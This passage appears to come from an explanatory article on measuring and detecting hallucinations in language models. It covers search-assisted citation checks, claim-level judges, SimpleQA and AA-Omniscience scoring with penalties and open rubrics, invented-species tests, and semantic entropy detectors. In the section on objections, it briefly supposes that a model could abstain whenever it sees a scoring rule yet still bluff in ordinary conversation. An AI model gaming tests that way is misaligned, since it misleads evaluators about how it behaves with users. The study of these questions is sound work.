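| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut GPT-5.2's by about 16 points, with the largest drops on research and medicine. The rate rose by two or three points in two of the eight comparisons, for Opus 4.5 on programming and GPT-5.2 on legal cases. Rises that small could easily be chance in samples of this size, so they are weak evidence that search does harm.

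Search reduced invented references much more than it reduced incorrect descriptions of real ones. On the research questions, reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Content failures fell too, but only to 29.5% and 51.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest that content failures stayed high partly because many papers are online mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopaedia-style pages. Some of Opus 4.5's lead on content may therefore come from choosing sources that were easier to read, though researchers may prefer citations to papers.

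### Reasoning, follow-up questions and obscure facts

Reasoning before answering reduced hallucination in some models but not others. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning off and in 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high effort. DeepSeek's average hallucination rate was 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it. More reasoning effort also produced longer answers with more citations, which gave the models more chances to be wrong. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with reasoning off and 920 at high effort.

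Hallucination rates rose over the course of conversations about law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. When GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning, 34 of the 166 wrong references in its first answers (20%) reappeared later, compared with 10 of 256 (4%) for Opus 4.5. Fewer than 10% reappeared for five of the seven models checked. Repeated references can explain only part of the increase, though a model could also build on a mistake without citing the same source again. In programming, the rate fell in later answers, probably because conversations that began with a request to build something narrowed to fixing one function.

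A separate test used 350 short questions, some about obscure facts and others about invented items. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which doesn't exist. The models tended to abstain on invented items and guess on obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains enough traces of a little-known item to make a guess seem worthwhile, but too few to get it right. Roig's results are less reassuring about invented items, since most of the open-weight models he tested often answered questions about things missing from their documents. But his models had tens of thousands of tokens of related text in context, which may have made an answer seem more likely to exist.

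### Where claim-level scores go wrong

The score depends on how the checker splits the answer into claims. The two sentences about Monperrus had a precision of 67% when split into three claims. If the checker keeps "received his PhD from the University of Rennes 1 in 2007" as one claim, the wrong year makes the whole claim false and precision drops to 50%. If it adds "Monperrus has a PhD" as a separate claim, precision rises to 75%. Scores from checkers that split answers differently therefore aren't comparable.

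*HalluHard* uses relatively large claims. Each contains a citation and everything the answer attributes to that source, and the claim fails if any part lacks support. In one case a model gave advice on teaching physics and cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck. The judge found that the book does recommend treating struggle as a chance to learn, but rejected the claim because the book did not contain the sample questions for physics pupils. Most of that advice would have passed if it had been split into smaller claims.

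Trivial claims inflate precision, just as padding raises an average sentence score, and adding recall to the score can make this worse. If the answer with three supported claims gained five obvious ones, such as that Monperrus is a researcher and has published papers, its F1@10 would rise from 0.46 to 0.89. SAFE's relevance filter would not remove them, because they are about the right person. Fan and colleagues avoid some of this inflation by checking only cited claims, but a false statement without a citation then goes unchecked, even though the prompt asks for citations.

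True claims also fail when the search misses the evidence. A legal answer cited *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a real 2003 appeals court decision, by its volume and page in the printed law reports. The judge model found the decision online but rejected the citation because it could not confirm the volume and page. A human annotator then found the citation correct. SAFE is more prone to this error because it reads the short extracts in search results, not the full pages. It rejected a particle physics claim because the extracts showed only that the cited review covered the general topic, while the full text supported the claim. Similarly, a FActScore checker treats any true fact missing from Wikipedia as unsupported.

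Missing evidence can also make a model look better. For legal claims, the judge is instructed not to count a hallucination if a website blocks access or fails to load. A model that cites many inaccessible pages would therefore get a lower hallucination rate than one that makes the same errors but cites accessible ones.

The judge can reach the wrong verdict even when it has the right evidence. To measure this, Fan and colleagues had a person review 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims. The person agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content. In another check, on claims from ten research answers, the judge's verdicts matched those of two human annotators about 88% of the time. These samples are small, but they suggest that a gap of one or two points between models on this benchmark means little.

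Some of the disagreement arose because the two annotators interpreted the standard differently. One wanted the source to use the claim's own terms, while the other accepted a paraphrase. The judge was also inconsistent. It was too strict about Dweck's book and too lenient about a trademark case over the name "Fish-Fri", where it accepted a general rule about puns that the court had never stated.

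Human labels are also imperfect. Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human annotators on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. The annotators had worked only from Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so the result partly reflects better access to evidence.

Monperrus had more reliable labels, since he was checking claims about his own life. He listed the false statements he had found across all the biographies and asked five judge models which of them appeared in each text. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest F1 score, at 0.93. Almost everything it reported was a real error, but it missed one error in eight. Claude Opus 4.5 (0.81) and GPT-5.2 (0.74) scored lower mostly because of false alarms, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.29.

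This task was easier than SAFE's because the judges already had the list of errors and did not need to search for evidence. They also could not catch a false statement missing from the list. The 0.93 therefore measures how well a model matches text to known errors, and a judge that has to find its own evidence will probably make more mistakes.

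## Scoring short answers when the model may decline

Short factual questions avoid much of this trouble. Each has a single correct answer, so the checker can use a reference answer and doesn't need to split the response into claims or search for evidence. SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 questions mentioned earlier, is a widely used example. It includes a question about which years the Mexican general Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A judge model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it right, wrong or not attempted. Combining the three counts into one score is difficult because any score has to assign a value to "I don't know".

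### Four rates from three outcomes

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's small models. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong, and declined the other 52. The older o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong, and declined 1. These counts yield at least four different rates.

| Rate | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
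|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers over all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers over all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers over attempted questions | 26 of 48, or 54% | 75 of 99, or 76% |
| Wrong answers over questions not answered correctly | 26 of 78, or 33% | 75 of 76, or 99% |

The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini but is much worse on the other three rates. For every hundred questions, it attempted 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong.

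The three error rates suit different purposes. Wrong answers as a share of all questions show how many false answers to expect over a day's questions. Wrong answers as a share of attempts show how far to trust an answer the model has already given. The last rate estimates how often the model answers when it lacks the knowledge to do so, and *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "hallucination rate". That benchmark also has a fourth outcome, the partially correct answer. For example, if a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the reference is 24.8, "25" is partially correct. The formula divides wrong answers by the sum of wrong, partially correct and declined ones, so a partially correct answer lowers the rate just as an abstention does.

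This last rate is easy to misread. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91% on it, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* warned readers that this did not mean 91% of all its answers were false. A made-up model that gets 95 questions right, gets 4 wrong and declines 1 has a hallucination rate of 80%, because it gave a wrong answer to four of the five questions it failed to get right. Another made-up model that gets 10 right, gets 18 wrong and declines 72 looks far safer, with a rate of 20%, but it gives its users more than four times as many false answers.

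### The guessing threshold

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and takes away *L* points for a wrong answer. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average. Answering beats abstaining when this average is above zero, which means *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Kalai and colleagues call *L*/(1 + *L*) the correctness threshold, *t*. The table gives *t* for four penalties, with the points that the two OpenAI models would have earned per 100 questions.

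| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

The first row is plain accuracy, which has no penalty for wrong answers. The threshold is therefore zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, where a random date is right once in 365 tries. Over a thousand such questions, a model that guesses scores about three points, while one that answers "I don't know" scores zero. With a penalty of 1, the same guesses would lose about 995 points.

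Even a very small penalty would change the order of the two models. Their scores are equal when 24 − 75*L* = 22 − 26*L*, or when *L* is about 0.04, so subtracting 0.05 points for each error would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

A test can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3. The two schemes are equivalent because subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns 1, 0.75 and 0 into 1, 0 and −3. Kalai and colleagues used partial credit in most of their experiments because it is easier to explain to a model.

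### How accuracy scores put pressure on models

This scoring rule can encourage guessing even if no model trains on the test, because developers who choose between model versions by accuracy favour the ones that guess. A model may already have a tendency to make things up from pretraining, and this optimisation pressure can act on it.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common the rule is by reviewing ten evaluations from four influential leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which judge models grade replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. Even WildBench may score "I don't know" below a reply containing hallucinations, because a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

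One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. This does not fill the gap, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated even though every answer was a hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that another specialised hallucination test would achieve little, because a model that improved on it by abstaining would lose points on most other benchmarks. They want the main benchmarks to change instead. Their reasoning is sound, but they have no record of a developer rejecting a version for abstaining too much, so it is less clear how strong the pressure against abstaining is in practice. OpenAI's own figures are some evidence against a very strong effect, since the company released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy on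 SimpleQA was two points lower than its predecessor's.

### The open-rubric experiment

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an "open rubric". A student who knows that errors lose marks guesses less, and a model could do the same. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether an open rubric would make a hallucination-reducing method rank well on a leaderboard.

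Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice, independently. The same model then read both answers and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the filter kept the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. Disagreement between repeated answers is a common warning sign of hallucination. In the first part of the experiment, the questions included nothing about scoring.

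| Model | Right, no filter | Right, with filter | Wrong, no filter | Wrong, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point. The filter removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also removed some right answers, so all four models lost accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the filter. For Gemini it removed 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones, and for GPT-5 it removed 7 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The filter is worthwhile for all four models if the penalty for an error is more than about half a point.

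In the second part, each question came with a statement of how much credit an abstention would earn, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. The filter now scored best for every model at every penalty. These are the average scores per question at the two lowest penalties.

| Model | *L*=0, no filter | *L*=0, with filter | *L*=1, no filter | *L*=1, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
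| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The win at zero penalty needs a caveat, because the filter worked differently there. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. Choosing between two attempts might have raised accuracy even without a stated rubric, which the experiment did not test. Each filtered answer also took at least three model calls, compared with one for an ordinary answer.

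The filter also improves scores when the prompt doesn't state the penalty. When the answers from the first part are scored with an unstated penalty of 1, the filter raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Most of the reward for caution comes from the penalty itself, but stating it lets the model adjust. Without any filter, telling Grok 4 about the penalty raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 had declined about a third of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt asked for a best guess.

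The same adjustment reversed the ranking of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. When both were told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, answering 21.8% of questions correctly compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy on the plain questions had come from declining to answer, not from having less knowledge than the older model.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four large models had negative scores without the filter, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the attempted answers were right, even though the prompt had in effect instructed the model to answer only if it was more than 75% sure. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

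### Objections to penalising wrong answers

GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the plain SimpleQA questions in the run by Kalai and colleagues, and many users would find that tiresome. A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right can also be useful when it is easy to check, as with a half-remembered film title. The experiment measured scores, not user satisfaction, so it can't show how much abstention people would tolerate. But open rubrics still leave room for guessing, because the model should give its best guess when the stated penalty is zero.

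A model could also offer a guess and label it as one, which would often suit the user best. Kalai and colleagues accept that marking answers as right, wrong or declined handles this badly. In one example from the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, a model is asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. It replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the grader must mark the reply as not attempted, so the model gets no credit for narrowing the question down to two names.

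A second objection is that some errors do much more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues agree, and contrast a made-up acronym with a made-up weight limit for a lift. A model suited to a penalty of 1 will answer when it is 60% sure, which is acceptable in a pub quiz but reckless when stating a lift's weight limit. They propose testing each model at several stated penalties to see whether it adapts. This is reasonable for researchers, but people who run leaderboards must still decide how much the results at each penalty count towards a model's overall score.

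Jackson and colleagues chose a penalty of one point for each error. They point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of the 36 they tested. None of the models did this. The most cautious attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. They suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point for each error, which would lower the threshold for answering from 50% to a third. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that always declined would still score 0.

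The third objection seems to me-free readers of benchmarks the most practical: users almost never state a penalty.

Kalai and colleagues concede that a model could learn to abstain whenever it sees a scoring rule and still bluff in ordinary conversation. Good results on open rubrics would not reveal this. One remedy is for a company that deploys a model to write a threshold into the instructions that precede every chat. Another is to leave the rule out and score each question with a penalty that suits its context. This would test whether the model can judge the stakes for itself, but people would have to agree on how harmful each error is.

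The AA-Omniscience prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. The scoring makes 50% confidence the threshold for answering, but a model that is 40% sure can't infer from the prompt that it should decline.

### A test with invented species

Some tests avoid choosing a penalty by asking only questions with no answer, so abstaining is always right. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, made up 200 bacterial names and gave them to 57 models released between 2023 and 2025. A quarter of the names were pairs of English words ("Amber Field"), and a quarter were invented Latin ("Solispira lumina"). The rest combined a real genus with an invented species name ("Mycobacterium ferrum") or an invented genus with a real species name ("Temporibacter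 coli").

Each model had to rate its knowledge of the species as limited, moderate or extensive, or reply "NA" if the name was not a recognised bacterium. Any rating counted as a hallucination, because none of the species exist. Over all the models, 34% of the 11,399 responses were hallucinations. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, 2.5% for GPT-5, 4% for Grok 4 and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta.

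The wording of the prompt affected weaker models. With the shortest of three prompts, Llama 3 8B claimed knowledge of 98% of the names. A longer prompt that explicitly told it to answer "NA" for unrecognised names lowered the rate only to 97.5%. The longest prompt, which also defined each level by criteria such as the number of published articles, lowered it to 74%.

A rating of "limited" is a mild hallucination, since the model invents no facts about the species. The longest prompt also defined "limited" partly as having fewer than ten scientific articles and no complete genome, which is true of a species that doesn't exist. The highest rates may therefore overstate how readily these models would describe an invented bacterium in detail.

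A low rate does not prove good judgement either, because a program that always replied "NA" would score perfectly. On real species, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4 replied "NA" about twice as often as the other models, so some of GPT-5-nano's success came from general caution. In *HalluHard*, where the questions were about real subjects and the answers were long, GPT-5-nano had the highest hallucination rate of any model, at 85.1%. Recognising an invented name appears to be a different skill from recognising the limits of one's knowledge about a real subject.

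### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tests whether models know the answer and whether they decline when they don't. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues kept those that were hard for leading models. The models answered from memory, without web search. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

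In November 2025, only 3 of the 36 models scored above zero. The table shows 3 of the 36. Some of its values are calculated from the published figures: both columns of wrong answers, Claude 4.1 Opus's hallucination rate, and the other two models' scores. The share of attempts excludes partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Hallucination rate | Score |
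|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% | −10 |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy but still scored well below zero, because when it couldn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low hallucination rate, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Among models with published sizes, larger ones answered more questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were not reliably lower.

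Scores have risen a great deal since then. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' results page for the version of its benchmark launched in October 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. This version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. A year earlier, the best score on an easier set of questions was 4.8.

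Most of this gain seems to come from higher accuracy. Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong (the difference between 79 and 67), which is roughly 57% of those it didn't get right. When its predecessor, Fable 5, set a record in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise attributed the score to accuracy, not to a low hallucination rate. (An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's place, so the record score is for the two models combined.) According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

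Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that its accuracy is at least 45%. Its accuracy can't be much above 66%, or its score would have put it among the top three. Within that range, Carbon gets only about 1.4% to 2.3% of all questions wrong, against about 12% for Fable 5.2. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Fable 5.2 is ahead at a penalty of 1, but Carbon would overtake it at a penalty between 1.2 and 3.5 and be far ahead at 9.

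LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. On an earlier version of the page, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place with 1%. A model can reach such a low rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

The benchmark also counts towards a general ranking, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in the company's overall Intelligence Index, and gives another 5% to one minus the hallucination rate, so wrong guesses lower a model's overall score.

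However, combining the two numbers in this way can lower a model's score when it learns a new answer, even if it makes no new mistakes. Suppose a model gets 79 out of 100 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 9, much like Fable 5.2. It gets 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for restraint, or 10.04 out of 15. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy points rise to 8.0. But its 12 errors are now a larger share of the 20 questions it didn't get right, so its restraint points fall to 2.0 and its total drops to 10.0. Using the benchmark's main score in the index would avoid this, because every additional right answer raises that score.

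## Detecting hallucination by asking the same question repeatedly

Every check so far has relied on something outside the model, such as a document, a web search or an answer key. A user who has none of these can still ask the model the same question again. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, but may give a different plausible answer each time if it hasn't learned the fact. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given the same prompt, the model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

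"Confabulation" here means an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, because it depends on the random numbers used in sampling. The term excludes errors that a model makes every time, for example because its training text repeated a misconception.

### Semantic entropy step by step

A program asks the model the same question ten times at temperature 1. It also takes one answer at temperature 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. Farquhar and colleagues treat the low-temperature answer as the model's best answer and mark it right or wrong.

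Second, the program groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?", although "Paris" alone is not a statement. The program uses a language model, GPT-3.5 in most of the experiments, to check entailment. It compares each new answer with the first answer in each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

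Third, each group gets a probability *p*. In the simplest version, this is the group's share of the answers. Finally, the program computes the entropy, a standard measure of spread:

- semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the groups

Suppose the ten answers about sotorasib fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 (the counts and the third answer are made up).

| Meaning | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
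|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3065 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3612 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2303 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.8980 |

The semantic entropy is 0.898 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With ten answers, it can range from 0, when all ten mean the same thing (one group with *p* = 1, and ln 1 = 0), to ln 10, or 2.303, when all ten differ in meaning. The score doesn't depend on which group is correct, so it would still be 0.898 if six answers had been G12D and three G12C.

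Grouping answers by meaning prevents differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. Ten correct answers, each worded differently, would score 2.303 if the program compared exact text, but they score 0 when it groups them by meaning.

The standard version of the method weights answers by the probability the model gave them instead of counting them. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.2 and "Lyon" 0.1, the Paris group has 0.7 and the Lyon group 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.875 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.377. For longer answers the program uses the average log-probability per token, because multiplying many token probabilities would make every long answer look unlikely. Farquhar and colleagues admit that this adjustment has little theoretical justification.

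Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, add that the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Their alternative lets an answer belong partly to several groups. Its performance improved quickly from three to ten answers, but hardly at all from ten to fifty.

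### Results of the original experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school maths problems). They withheld any accompanying passages because the models made too few errors when given them.

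They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
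| P(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer, after seeing the alternatives | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy | Ten answers, not grouped | 0.691 |
| Hidden-state probe | The model's internal numbers | 0.687 |

The gap between the first and third rows shows how much the grouping adds. An AUROC of 0.79 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the right answer is rated more uncertain about one time in five. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage might be smaller on today's models.

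One generated biography of a person might describe their family and the next their career, so comparing whole biographies would not work. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the program computed the entropy of each set of three answers together with the original claim, then averaged the six results. If more than half of the answers to a question contained words such as "unknown" or "not available", the program set the uncertainty to its maximum, because repeated refusals would otherwise have counted as agreement.

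This detector had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true, but it needed 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 21 biographies.

### SelfCheckGPT, token entropy and hidden-state probes

SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method from 2023, also samples several answers, but it measures how well they agree with one particular answer. In the sotorasib example, four of the ten samples disagree with "G12C" and seven disagree with "G12D", so a simple version of SelfCheckGPT would rate G12D as more doubtful. Semantic entropy instead gives one score to the whole question.

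In *Decoding Memories*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on two small models, using 400 questions from each of four datasets. The table gives AUROC averaged over the datasets, calculated from their published figures. Length-normalised entropy uses the average token log-probability of the sampled answers, without grouping the answers.

| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
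| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Semantic entropy did best on every dataset, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to SelfCheckGPT. Gao and colleagues chose a SelfCheckGPT variant that measures how similar two texts are, which may miss a single changed name or number, while semantic entropy used GPT-3.5 to judge meaning. For semantic entropy, counting answers worked about as well as weighting them by probability. The scores differed by at most 0.003 on any dataset, so the method doesn't need token probabilities.

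Gao and colleagues estimate that such methods take five to ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer. Much of the extra computation is repeated because many answers to the same question begin with the same words. Reusing the computation for these shared openings and reducing the randomness of unimportant words made generation 1.9 to 2.8 times faster, with little change in average AUROC.

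Other detectors need only one answer. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) computes the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token and averages it over the answer. In the earlier birthday example, the token for the month has an entropy of 0.83 nats, while a token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing. A single doubtful name can have little effect on the average of a long sentence, so a second version also uses the highest values in the answer and learns from labelled answers how much weight to give them. The method can mark doubtful words while the model is still writing.

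Token entropy doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the wording. A model asked which country has fado as its national music could begin with "Portugal" or with "Fado is". The first token then has high entropy, even though both openings lead to the same answer.

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it answers. Farquhar and colleagues trained theirs on answers already marked right or wrong. It did worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets, which is a serious weakness in a detector meant for unfamiliar questions. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models rarely give. Moslonka and colleagues describe a probe that instead predicts semantic entropy from a single answer. This avoids repeated sampling, but the probe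 would presumably make the same mistakes as semantic entropy.

### Errors that repeat every time

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a correct answer given ten times. Taking more samples does not help, because these methods measure how much a model's answers vary, and a model can repeat an answer without any evidence for it. The consistency filter that Kalai and colleagues applied to SimpleQA, which compares two answers, has the same limitation.

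Such errors may not disappear as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that they remain as frequent, or become more frequent, in larger models. Four common types of detector all had clear trouble detecting them, including types that do not compare answers. A probe that also drew on a second model did better. But different models can make the same error. Gemini 3 Pro and two other models all gave the same wrong year, 2007, for Monperrus's PhD, so comparing any two of them would have shown agreement.

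*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often this happens with newer models. The study used seven datasets and collected ten answers to most questions from each of four models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous trivia to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

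A hypothetical example shows how this affects AUROC. Suppose the entropy is zero for 80% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. If one wrong and one right answer are picked at random, both have zero entropy 72% of the time, and AUROC counts each tie as half. Even if the remaining 20% of wrong answers all had higher entropy than every right answer, AUROC would be only 0.20 + 0.36 = 0.56.

The results for GPT-5.4 are similar. The table omits a seventh dataset, which had only 30 questions.

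| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token-based (TopK) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance questions from AA-Omniscience | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Ambiguous trivia (AmbigQA) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Summaries of invented financial texts | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
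| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy scores close to chance on four of the six datasets, far below the 0.79 of the original experiment. The use of newer models is probably not the main reason, since Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, did no better. The tests also differed. For instance, Farquhar and colleagues withheld the SQuAD passages, while Pawar and colleagues supplied them.

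The grouping method may matter even more. Instead of testing entailment, Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough. This method can easily treat two summaries that differ in one figure as the same. In their own tests, Li and Du found that this kind of similarity alone gave worse results than entailment alone. The graded similarity column uses the same numbers but keeps small differences instead of sorting answers into groups, and its scores rise to 0.75 on the summaries and 0.77 on the cheques. Some of the errors that appeared identical had therefore varied. The formula cannot detect an error that is truly repeated, but the figures of 39% to 99% probably overstate how common such errors are.

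Token probabilities helped detect some of the missed errors. On six of the seven datasets, when all the answers fell into one group, the median token-based score was higher for hallucinations than for sound answers. But 21% to 56% of the hallucinations in such cases scored lower than the typical sound answer. The combined detector learns from both signals and needs labelled examples from the same kind of task. Versions of it came first or joint first in 11 of 26 comparisons between methods. The exact ranking is uncertain because none of the datasets had more than 200 questions and the leading method's margin of error always overlapped with a rival's.

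Repeated sampling can also make the opposite mistake and flag correct answers when a question has more than one. For example, AmbigQA includes the question of how many jury members there are in a criminal trial, and its accepted answers are 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all four over ten attempts has high semantic entropy even though every answer is supported.

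### Temperature as a setting of the instrument

In these methods, temperature is a setting of the measuring instrument, separate from the temperature at which the user's answer was written. Farquhar and colleagues judged an answer written at 0.1 by the spread of ten others sampled at 1. (How temperature affects the accuracy of the answers themselves is a different question.)

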